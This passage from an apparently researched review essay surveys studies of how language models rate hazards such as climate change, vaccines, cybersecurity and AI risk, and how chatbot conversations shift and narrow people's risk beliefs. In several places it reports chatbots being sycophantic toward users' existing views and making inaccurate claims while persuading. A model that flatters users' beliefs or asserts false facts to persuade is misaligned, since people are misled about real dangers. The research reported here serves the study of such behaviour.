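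Web search made a large difference. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 89.3 percent of the labels and its lean almost vanished. But the IPCC's reports are public and print the label at the end of each statement, so a model that can search may just be finding the answer. That still helps users, who can often look up answers this way too, but the result is weaker evidence about questions without published answers. Giving models more room to reason increased their overconfidence. Kauk, however, found that longer reasoning widened the models' stated uncertainty about AI, so its effect may depend on the question or may have changed in the year between the two studies.

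In *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the questions from the People's Climate Vote 2024, a telephone survey of 73,765 people in 77 countries. The models generally expressed more concern than the average respondent, especially about future risks and long-term commitments. They were less consistent on immediate action, where some differed greatly from human opinion.

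Locatelli and colleagues also measured how much each model's pattern of answers differed from each country's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The typical difference between a model and its closest country was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between countries that are neighbours or culturally similar. So the models did not closely resemble any population, including those of the rich Western countries whose opinions many people have feared they would reproduce. The researchers also describe a wide range of opinions among the models. Several were small and all are now old, and the narrowing that Kauk found among newer models may have happened on climate questions too, so the survey is worth repeating.

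Models' answers that show more concern about climate change than the public's are not necessarily wrong, since climate scientists may also be more concerned than the public. The claim that models exaggerate climate change is plausible, but it depends heavily on one company's models because only the thesis compares the severity of impacts with an expert standard.

### What models predict about other people's climate opinions

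A chatbot could describe a hazard accurately and still mislead people about what others think of it. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) described 978 respondents from a representative American survey to six models, using characteristics such as age, sex, race, income and politics. The models then predicted each person's answers to 20 questions about climate change.

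The models' predictions had 27.9 percent less variance than the real answers, or a standard deviation about 15 percent smaller. The models overestimated concern about the climate in groups that had little and underestimated it in groups that had a lot, which suggests that they make Americans look more alike than they are.

Even a perfect forecaster who knew only people's demographic details would produce part of this effect, because they would have to give the same answer for everyone who shared those details and would miss all the variation within each group. Kim, Wang and colleagues deliberately left out people's other attitudes, since anyone using a model in place of a survey would usually lack that information.

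The models predicted that women would be more concerned about the climate than men among white, Hispanic and Black Americans. This was true for white and Hispanic Americans, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models also overstated the concern of Black respondents overall.

The models generally understate differences of opinion between groups, but they can exaggerate how far very conservative respondents differ from everyone else. After adjustment for other characteristics, the models underestimated this group's concern, relative to moderates, by more than any other group's. The error was small for white respondents and large for Black men.

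These were simulations of individual survey respondents, which researchers and perhaps government agencies might want. An ordinary user is more likely to ask what Americans in general think, and a chatbot with web access could answer by quoting a poll.

### Vaccines, COVID-19 and bird flu

There are fewer audits of what chatbots tell people about disease than one might expect, given how many people ask about health, and they mostly check facts. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) put 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish to the free versions of four chatbots in March 2026. The questions came from a vaccine website run by Polish public health bodies. Gemini answered 98 percent correctly, DeepSeek 97 percent, Microsoft's Copilot 92 percent and ChatGPT 86 percent.

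Ten of the questions concerned COVID-19 vaccines for children, a controversial subject in Poland. On these, the four chatbots gave 5 wrong answers out of 40, compared with 25 out of 360 on the whole test. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed a question on why children should have the vaccine and another on whether its mRNA causes long-term harm. The two products run on the same generation of OpenAI's models, so this is a clear case of monoculture, with two brands sharing one source of error. But all four chatbots also chose a wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine, which a common supplier can't explain.

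The overall results look much better than those of a widely covered audit in *BMJ Open*. Researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Experts judged 49.6 percent of the answers at least somewhat problematic, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

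The two audits conflict less than they seem. The *BMJ Open* researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, so their results show how the chatbots behave under pressure, not how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer. They also counted incomplete answers as problematic and tested models a year older than those in the other audit. Even so, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good, study warns*.

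*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no errors in the statistics that chatbots gave about the HPV vaccine, but some answers contradicted themselves. Anthropic's Claude, for example, first answered that no group has significantly more problems with the vaccine, then listed people who should avoid it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems. The share of clinically acceptable answers ranged from 74 percent for Grok 4.1 to 88 percent for ChatGPT-5.5.

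None of this shows whether chatbots make diseases or vaccines look more dangerous than they are. A chatbot could pass a test on who should have the HPV vaccine and still lead a parent to overestimate the side effects. When Siebielec and Raciborski asked for the advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccination, all four chatbots listed adverse reactions among the disadvantages. The reviewers found the answers correct but short on detail, partly because they had set a limit of 200 words. If an answer mentions side effects without saying how often they occur, readers have to estimate the frequency themselves, so millions of people could read it and still disagree about the risk as much as they did before.

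Studies of what chatbots say about bird flu are even rarer, if any exist. The gap matters because people have few settled beliefs and many questions during a new outbreak. The models' training text would be out of date, so the chatbots' answers would depend on what they found on the web that week. Good results on childhood vaccines, which doctors have studied for decades, are a poor guide to how well chatbots would answer questions about a new outbreak.

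### General attitudes to risk

If models had a general leaning toward caution, it might affect their answers about every hazard, including those that nobody has audited. Economists and psychologists have long measured such leanings in people. They distinguish how dangerous a person thinks a situation is from how willing that person is to take the risk. For example, two drivers may agree that a road is icy, but only one may be willing to drive on it.

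Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, applied that distinction in three tasks: flying a simulated drone through wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and investing money. Six models from different companies and 100 people rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions, which the researchers sorted into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive. The relationship between rating and decision measures attitude to risk. Someone who acts boldly despite rating the danger highly has a greater appetite for risk than someone who backs off at the same rating.

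The people ranged from strongly cautious to strongly aggressive, while the six models fell in a narrow band near the human average. Five of the models ranked in nearly the same order of caution in all three tasks, so a model that was more cautious than the others with the drone was usually more cautious with patients and money too. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive of the six with the drone but the most cautious in the other two tasks.

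Six models are very few for a claim about range, because six people drawn from the 100 would also usually span less than the whole group. Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training averages the preferences of many human raters and so produces a middling attitude, but they did not test this.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) did test an effect of post-training, and with many more models. It measured the attitudes to risk of 50 models in five ways. In one task, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it on a bet with a 67 percent chance of losing the stake and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), so a player indifferent to risk would stake everything. Some models always did, while others staked little or nothing.

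The researchers then gave five of the models extra training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a fall of 2 to 8 percent in its appetite for risk. The retrained models stayed cautious even when the prompt told them to enjoy taking risks, and some refused to invest at all. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, this is better evidence that such training causes caution than a comparison of finished products would be. The experiment does not show how strong the effect is in companies' post-training, which has many other aims.

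Ouyang and colleagues found wide differences between models, whereas the other study found only a narrow range. This may be because the studies tested different models on different tasks, and betting at stated odds is very different from steering a drone. The measurements may also be unreliable.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks designed for people. A good personality questionnaire asks about the same trait in opposite ways, for instance with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Among about 21,000 people, those who agreed more with items of the first kind agreed much less with items of the second. But models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other.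 The models differed mainly in how high on the scale they answered, whatever the question. On the personality scales, this tendency explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people.

The preference for certain answer letters was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. It can also distort tests of risk-taking. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will appear risk-seeking.

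Some of the tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used are open to this objection. In one, the model rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In another, it chooses how many dollars to stake, and in a third it picks from six gambles, which in the printed example run from the safest, A, to the riskiest, F. In all three, low numbers or early letters count as caution. A model that tends to pick low numbers or early letters regardless of risk would therefore seem to have a stable attitude to risk, and extra training could change that tendency without changing the attitude. Ouyang and colleagues did shuffle the options in a different task, in which the model describes itself as risk-averse, neutral or risk-loving. The drone task is less exposed to this problem because it infers caution from a model's moves rather than from a label it chooses.

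Kauk's result deserves the same suspicion. A model that tends to give small round numbers would put the risk from AI at 0.1, and might give the same figure for many other risks. An easy check would be to ask the model for the probability that humanity will avoid the catastrophe. Answers near 90 percent would make the 0.1 look much more like a consistent estimate.

### Cybersecurity

Models rate cybersecurity risks lower than people do, although a general leaning toward caution would suggest higher ratings. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 scenarios in which a company answers a question about its defences, such as whether it keeps a list of its software or trains its staff. Five models and 50 professionals rated the risk in each scenario from 0 to 10. The models averaged 1.94 and the professionals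 3.60, and the models' average was lower in all 18 scenarios.

The models' ratings broadly matched the professionals' on which scenarios were worse, with a correlation of 0.81. If the professionals had adopted the models' ratings, they would have kept much the same priorities but become less worried, shifting together toward complacency.

The wording of the scenarios may explain much of the gap. Pinto and colleagues modelled the companies' answers on real ones, which tend to be rosy. One company reports that it has inventoried about 85 percent of its software and describes its records as well established. A professional who has read many such answers may discount them, while a model may take them at face value. The models could recognize bad security, since in a preliminary test they responded sensibly to companies that answered "no" to everything.

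Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that the models *underestimated* the risks is also too strong. There is no record of which companies suffered attacks, so the study compared the models with the opinions of 50 professionals, who may have been too worried. Only 21 of them worked in information security, and most of the rest came from other parts of the technology industry.

A study of how much AI could help criminals also produced lower figures. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, would change as AI systems became more capable. The experts discussed their estimates and then revised them. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five imaginary experts with different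 backgrounds.

The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6 percent of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70 percent, which also lowered its estimate of the total risk. Quantities were also where the experts disagreed most with each other. A probability can't go above 1, but an estimate of the number of criminals has no upper limit, and the model seems to have avoided high estimates.

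The imaginary experts also disagreed with one another less than the real ones did. This is unsurprising, since one model played all five, but it suggests that asking a single chatbot to answer as several people may not produce a wide range of opinion.

### Whether the bias has one direction

Measurements so far don't show that models consistently exaggerate danger, as they might if post-training made them cautious. That explanation fits the climate results but not the cybersecurity results. Results also differ within the subject of AI. The typical model gives a higher estimate of extinction risk than the typical researcher, but one model gave lower estimates than experts of how much AI will help ransomware gangs. Cautious choices may also have little to do with estimates of danger, since a chatbot could judge a risk correctly and still advise its user to stay at home.

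Some of the reversal may come from differences between the groups of people the models were compared with. Many scientists negotiate over the evidence to produce IPCC ratings, which tend to be guarded. Security professionals rate risks one by one, and their job rewards them for spotting trouble. A model whose answers fell between those of the two groups would look alarmist beside the scientists and complacent beside the professionals, even if it had no general tendency to overstate or understate risk.

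Another possibility is that models follow the tone of the text they draw on. Writing about climate change is full of warnings, and the companies in the cybersecurity scenarios were describing themselves. If so, the direction of the error would depend on who has written most about a hazard and how they wanted it to sound, and it could differ between two questions about the same hazard. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain the results better than a general tendency toward alarm.

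Studies find low variety in models' answers more consistently than a lean in either direction, though the climate survey and the betting tasks include exceptions. If both patterns carried over to public opinion, people who relied on chatbots might become more worried about the climate and less worried about their passwords, and agree with one another more closely about both.

Repeating *Rating the Risks* with the same models as participants would settle which hazards they inflate and which they play down. The models would rate the paper's list of hazards, with the questions worded in both directions, and a sample of the public would answer the same questions. The audits have checked almost everything models say about pandemics except the size of the risk, so it is not known whether models overstate or understate it.

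## How far a conversation moves one person's belief about a hazard

Similar answers can make people's beliefs more alike only if people believe them. The advice weight, w, expresses how far a person does so. It is the share of the distance between the person's own view and the chatbot's answer that the person moves:

w = (belief after − belief before) ÷ (chatbot's answer − belief before)

In the earlier pandemic example, Ana moved from 10 percent to 20 percent after reading the chatbot's estimate of 30 percent, so her w was 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its answer.

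A trial could measure w directly by asking people for a number, recording the number the chatbot gives them, and then asking again. Most trials instead measure how strongly people agree with a statement or how likely they are to do something, so their results give only a rough idea of w.

Trials also differ in what researchers have the chatbot do. In a persuasion trial, they instruct it to persuade people to accept a position. In an information trial, people ask the chatbot questions or discuss a topic with it, and it has no instruction to persuade them. In a writing trial, the chatbot suggests words while people write. Only information trials resemble ordinary consultation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that even in political conversations, 89.5 percent of users' messages were for finding information, writing, or processing documents. But the largest experiment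 on changing people's minds is a persuasion trial.

### Models told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. They moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position compared with people who had no such conversation, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start.

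Someone who disagrees with a position is at least 50 points away from complete agreement. If complete agreement counts as the model's answer, a shift of 15.2 points means an average w of no more than about 0.3. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move these people 26.5 points, which would put w at no more than about 0.5. These figures are for opinions about policy, and people may hold estimates of danger more firmly or less firmly than those.

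The models persuaded people mostly through facts, or apparent facts. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Giving the model details about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

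An ordinary chatbot may be persuasive without being told to persuade, because it tends to fill its answers with factual claims, which need not be true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another model to invent information made that model less accurate but no more persuasive. People seem to respond to the amount of information, so a detailed wrong answer about a hazard might change their beliefs about as much as a detailed correct one.

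Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people about 10.5 points, while a 200-word message written by the same model moved them 6.9. People who read an AI summary above their search results and ask nothing further may be more like those who read the message.

### Changing sceptics' minds about climate change

Climate change was one of the first hazards that researchers tested in this way. In 2021 and 2022, more than 3,000 people chatted with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. They could discuss the topic however they wished, according to UW–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*. Business Insider India reported that the people least supportive of climate science moved 6 percent closer to the supportive end of the scale, although they enjoyed the conversation less than others did.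 Part of that shift may be statistical, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time.

Two later trials used ChatGPT and deliberately recruited doubters. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, studied 1,947 people who had reservations about climate change or climate action. Hornsey and colleagues (2025), in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, studied groups of 949 and 333 sceptics. Both trials found some movement toward the scientific view, but Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* described the effects in the Hornsey trial as small and inconsistent.

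The two trials had different aims and comparison groups, which makes their results less comparable. Remshard and colleagues note that Czarnek's team reduced specific reservations, while Hornsey's team tried to reduce scepticism in general. A specific doubt, such as whether volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do, has an answer, but people who are sceptical in general can remain so after giving up any one reason for doubt. Czarnek's comparison group talked with a chatbot about an unrelated topic, while Hornsey's read a press release about a climate report. If the press release changed some minds, it would have made the chatbot's effect in that trial look smaller.

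Neither trial shows how the typical user would respond. Sceptics start far from the scientific consensus, so even a small w could move them several points, while the same w would not move someone who already agrees with the chatbot.

### Vaccines

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, to the parents' knowledge, had not had the HPV vaccine. Some parents received no information. Others spent at least three minutes reading government health material or talking with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Before the trial, the average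 rating was 27.

The researchers reported the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by a standard deviation. Compared with no information, the government material had an effect of 0.53 and the chatbot 0.48. A chatbot that wrote shorter, more conversational messages had an effect of 0.33. The changes in the parents' answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, so an effect of 0.48 was probably about 12 points. If the chatbot's position counts as 100, the parents moved 12 of the 73 points between them and the chatbot, which gives a w of about 0.16.

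By the same calculation, a government leaflet has a w of about 0.18. The chatbot format therefore adds little, at least compared with a well-written page that parents actually read. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups before giving their answers, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes in China, with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, to two weeks with a vaccine chatbot or to usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1 percent of parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the usual-care group. Nearly half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent of the other group. Because the usual-care group received nothing new, the trial can't show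 how much of the difference came from parents changing their minds about the danger and how much came from a simple reminder.

The Center for Global Development also reported a trial in which a scripted chatbot on Facebook made unvaccinated people in Kenya and Nigeria more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* found a similar effect among American parents hesitant about the measles vaccine. But researchers designed all of these chatbots to promote vaccination, and a parent who asks ChatGPT about side effects may get a more balanced answer.

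### Ordinary questions

The best evidence on ordinary questions comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,147 British adults rated true and false statements on climate change, COVID-19, immigration and criminal justice. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again.

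Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the changes were nearly identical in the two groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, all now old. The researchers note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a difference, which seems to contradict the results of Hackenburg and colleagues. This may be partly because the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed half the people toward a statement and half away from it, the two effects would cancel out in the average. The experiment is therefore weak evidence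 that people resist persuasion.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT with Google on vaccine safety and crime rates. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google.

Remshard and colleagues also included a web search group in their climate trial. Participants ranked 14 actions by how much each cuts emissions. On average, they placed an action 4.26 places from its correct position with no help, 4.23 with the ordinary chatbot, 4.18 with web search and 4.01 with a chatbot that had climate facts and personal details in its instructions. Random ranking would give an average error of about 4.6 places, so even the best group did only moderately better than chance. The difference between the best group and the web search group was not statistically significant.

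A small change like this does not necessarily mean w is small. The participants may have ignored the ordinary chatbot or believed it when it was wrong, or it may never have mentioned most of the 14 actions. Only comparing each person's ranking with what the chatbot told them could distinguish these explanations.

Chatbots can also change people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six chatbots about either policy proposals or travel. The proposals included rules for AI chatbots and policies on climate and energy. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the others. These averages count movement in either direction, and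 people seldom give the same answer twice, so some of the movement would have happened without the conversation.

Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues with one another. The six chatbots had similar effects, and no differences between them remained significant after correction for the number of tests. If that holds for hazards too, it may matter little which company's chatbot a person consults. These average shifts don't show whether the participants' opinions ended up closer together.

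### Concern about AI

No published trial seems to have measured whether discussing the dangers of AI with an ordinary chatbot makes people more or less worried about them. The closest is *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), which tested the effect of a first encounter with a chatbot rather than of reading what one says about danger. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, some of the study's 220 participants talked briefly with one based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot itself and of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas.

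Headlines can also change how much people worry about AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Neuroscience News reported that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but that they still worried more about present harms such as discrimination.

At a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 89 people surveyed had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Estimates changed less among those who already knew more about the subject. Since language models' estimates are typically near 10 percent, the same people might have become less worried if they had asked a chatbot instead, although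 the models and the audience were not asked identical questions.

At least one chatbot exists to convince people that AI is dangerous. The forum post *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes users' ratings of how far the chatbot changed their minds. In the comments, a developer worries that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. A trial with a comparison group would be simple to run, and it should include an ordinary chatbot, because far more people use one.

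### Help with writing

People also encounter a model's views when they use it to write. Someone drafting a letter to a council about a chemical plant may accept a suggested phrase that makes the plant sound more dangerous than they had thought. A 2026 study in *Science Advances* tested whether such suggestions change attitudes. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people took part in two experiments, and those who wrote with a deliberately biased assistant later expressed attitudes closer to its position.

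Biased AI autocomplete shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most users did not notice the bias, and warnings made little difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty, standardized testing in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

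Writers may find suggestions hard to resist because they haven't asked for an opinion and so have no obvious reason to weigh one. But the researchers made their assistant favor one side, and ordinary assistants may do so less strongly or not at all. None of the three topics is a hazard in the usual sense, and people may have firmer views about the death penalty than about a chemical they have never heard of. The experiments show that writing suggestions can change attitudes, but not how much they change beliefs about risk.

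### How long the change lasts

Most of these results come from answers people gave minutes after a conversation. A few trials contacted participants again later. One of these, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), concerned conspiracy theories rather than a hazard. GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people who believed such theories, using evidence tailored to each person, and their belief fell by about 20 percent. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters.

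| Trial | Subject | Time since conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsey and colleagues | Climate scepticism | 2 weeks | None |
| Czarnek and colleagues | Reservations about climate change | 1 month | About 36% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political positions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | HPV vaccination | 45 days | None detected |
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Still present |
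| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Social and political issues | About 10 months | 14% |

The figures for the two climate trials come from Remshard and colleagues. If the effect faded over a month as it did in the Hackenburg trial, a w of 0.3 straight after a conversation would fall to between 0.11 and 0.13. The conspiracy result is the most encouraging for correcting false beliefs, and the vaccine result is the least encouraging.

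The effects of other persuasive material fade too, but in the vaccine trial the effect of the government material lasted longer than that of the chatbots. It was still 0.17 at 45 days, or about 6 points, according to ReachMD. It isn't clear why. Only 893 of the 1,297 parents answered the last survey, so the trial could have missed a small lasting effect of the chatbots.

### Facts, worry and action

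A conversation can change how likely people think a hazard is without changing how much they worry about it or what they intend to do, so a trial that measures vaccination plans is not a substitute for one that measures fear of the vaccine.

In the climate trial, people who used the personalized chatbot scored 3.56 on a 1-to-5 scale for their intention to take the most effective actions, compared with 3.36 for people who did a web search. But the two groups had ranked the actions about equally well, and better rankings did not explain the stronger intentions. Support for climate policies barely differed between the groups, perhaps because it was already around 85 out of 100.

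Remshard and colleagues conclude that the ordinary chatbot also strengthened intentions, but their figures give little support for this. The ordinary chatbot's users scored 3.43, against 3.40 for people who had no help. The lack of a significant difference between its users and the climate chatbot's users does not show that its users' intentions had risen.

In the HPV trial, intentions rose, but there was no measurable change in parents' general hesitancy about vaccines or in how many reported having their child vaccinated. An action that takes a few seconds may be easier to influence than vaccination, which requires an appointment and often the teenager's cooperation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models could get people to sign real British petitions, which takes one click.

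Researchers have paid the least attention to worry. In the trial by Schmidt and colleagues, people became less afraid of the chatbot while becoming more critical of its abilities, so fear and factual judgment need not move together. *The As-If Machine* (2026) comes closer to measuring the emotional side of risk. It compared personalized AI scenarios with expert-written scenarios and an unrelated interactive task, and found that the personalized ones could make distant policy risks feel close. But a person could feel closer to a danger without thinking it more likely.

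### Why the effect can't be multiplied by the number of users

Multiplying the effect measured in a persuasion trial by the number of chatbot users would greatly overstate how much chatbots change a population's beliefs about a hazard. Suppose a trial moves participants' beliefs by 10 points. If only a fifth of the population asks about the hazard, an ordinary answer has half the effect of a persuasive one, and 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, the population's average has moved by 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4 points. The three fractions are invented, but each represents a real difference between a trial and ordinary life.

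Persuasion trials usually compare people who talk to a chatbot with people who receive no relevant information. Outside a trial, someone who did not ask a chatbot might have searched the web or asked a doctor, and these trials do not measure the effect of using a chatbot instead of those sources. The results of Luettgau and colleagues suggest that switching from search to a chatbot changes average beliefs very little, even though each conversation changes the beliefs of the person having it. The switch could still affect how much people's beliefs differ, since people who search may read different pages.

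People in a trial also have conversations that they might never choose to have. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a long, demanding discussion of politics with a chatbot outside a paid survey. What the chatbot writes also depends partly on the person. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are assigned to the same kind of conversation but are likely to have very different ones. Random assignment therefore lets researchers measure the average effect of being offered a conversation, but not the effect of any particular content, and that average may change when different people talk to the chatbot.

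In ordinary use, people also ask about hazards from different viewpoints. One person might ask why reactors are so dangerous, while another asks why the public fears them so much. If a chatbot tends to be sycophantic, agreeing with the view its user has expressed, it could push these two people's beliefs in opposite directions, and the changes would cancel out in the average.

Multiplication could also give an underestimate. Most of these trials tested one or two conversations, and the effect may not have time to fade if someone asks about the same hazard every few weeks.

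## Whether people's beliefs end up closer together

Chatbots could bring people's beliefs closer together while barely moving the average, as in the invented pandemic example. Researchers have studied changes in the average far more often than changes in the spread, so it helps to first work out how the spread should change if people move partway toward what a chatbot tells them.

### A formula for the spread

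Rearranging the definition of the advice weight, w, gives each person's new belief:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × chatbot's answer

If w is 0.2, the new belief is four-fifths old belief and one-fifth answer. Someone who thought a catastrophe was 70 percent likely and read an answer of 10 percent would drop to 58 percent. Someone who thought it impossible and read the same answer would rise to 2 percent. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 70 points to 56. The gap between any two people who read that answer shrinks by the same proportion, so the standard deviation of their beliefs also falls by a fifth.

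In practice people read somewhat different answers, and this puts back some variety. If the answer a person gets has nothing to do with what they already believed, the two sources of variety combine through their squares:

(new spread)² = (1 − w)² × (old spread)² + w² × (spread of answers)²

In Kauk's figures on existential risk from AI, the AI researchers' estimates have a mean of 16.2 percent and a standard deviation of 23 points, while the language models' have a mean of 10.2 percent and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If everyone in a population with the researchers' beliefs consulted one of the models at random, with a w of 0.2, the new mean would be 0.8 × 16.2 + 0.2 × 10.2, or 15.0 percent. The new standard deviation would be the square root of (0.8 × 23)² + (0.2 × 4.6)², which is the square root of 338.6 + 0.8, or 18.4 points.

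AI researchers are only an illustration here, since they are not the public and nobody had them consult a chatbot and answer again. In this example, the mean moves by only 1.2 points, while the spread falls by 4.6.

The differences between the models' answers hardly affect the spread. If everyone had read the same answer, it would still have been 18.4 points to one decimal place. With a w of 0.2, the spread would stop falling only if the answers had a standard deviation three times that of people's beliefs, which is impossible for percentages when the beliefs' standard deviation is already 23 points. So if answers are unrelated to what people already think, some convergence is almost guaranteed. Repeated consultations would reduce the spread further, to 7.5 points after five consultations with the same answer each time and no forgetting in between.

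### Sycophancy and uneven use

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, so their answers often depend on what the user already thinks. Suppose a chatbot gives an answer halfway between its usual one and the user's view. The person who believes 70 percent now reads 40 percent instead of 10, and drops to 64 percent instead of 58. The spread across the population falls only to 20.7 points. Shifting the answers this way has almost the same effect as halving w.

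A chatbot that repeated each user's view would leave the spread at 23. In this formula, a chatbot's agreement with its users slows convergence but can't reverse it. The chatbot would widen the spread only if it stated views more extreme than its users', for example by telling the person who believes 70 percent that the true figure is 90 percent.

Uneven use of a chatbot can move people's beliefs further apart even without sycophancy. Suppose everyone thinks a hazard is 20 percent likely. Half of them ask a chatbot, which gives an estimate of 10 percent, and they move halfway toward it. Half the population now believes 15 percent and the other half still believes 20 percent. The standard deviation has risen from 0 to 2.5 percentage points, although every user received the same answer.

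The spread grew only because people agreed closely at the start. If the initial standard deviation of their beliefs had been above about 4 points, the convergence among users would have outweighed the new gap between users and non-users, and the spread would have fallen. Uneven use is therefore most likely to divide people over hazards on which they broadly agree but the chatbot gives a different answer. When people already disagree about a hazard, uneven use mostly reduces how much their beliefs converge.

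The table applies these complications to the population with the AI researchers' beliefs. Every row starts with w = 0.2. The row for fading assumes that 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their persuasion trial.

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone asks | 16.2 | 23.0 |
| Everyone asks | 15.0 | 18.4 |
| Everyone asks, and answers go halfway to the user's view | 15.6 | 20.7 |
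| Half the people ask | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Everyone asks, and most of the effect fades | 15.7 | 21.2 |
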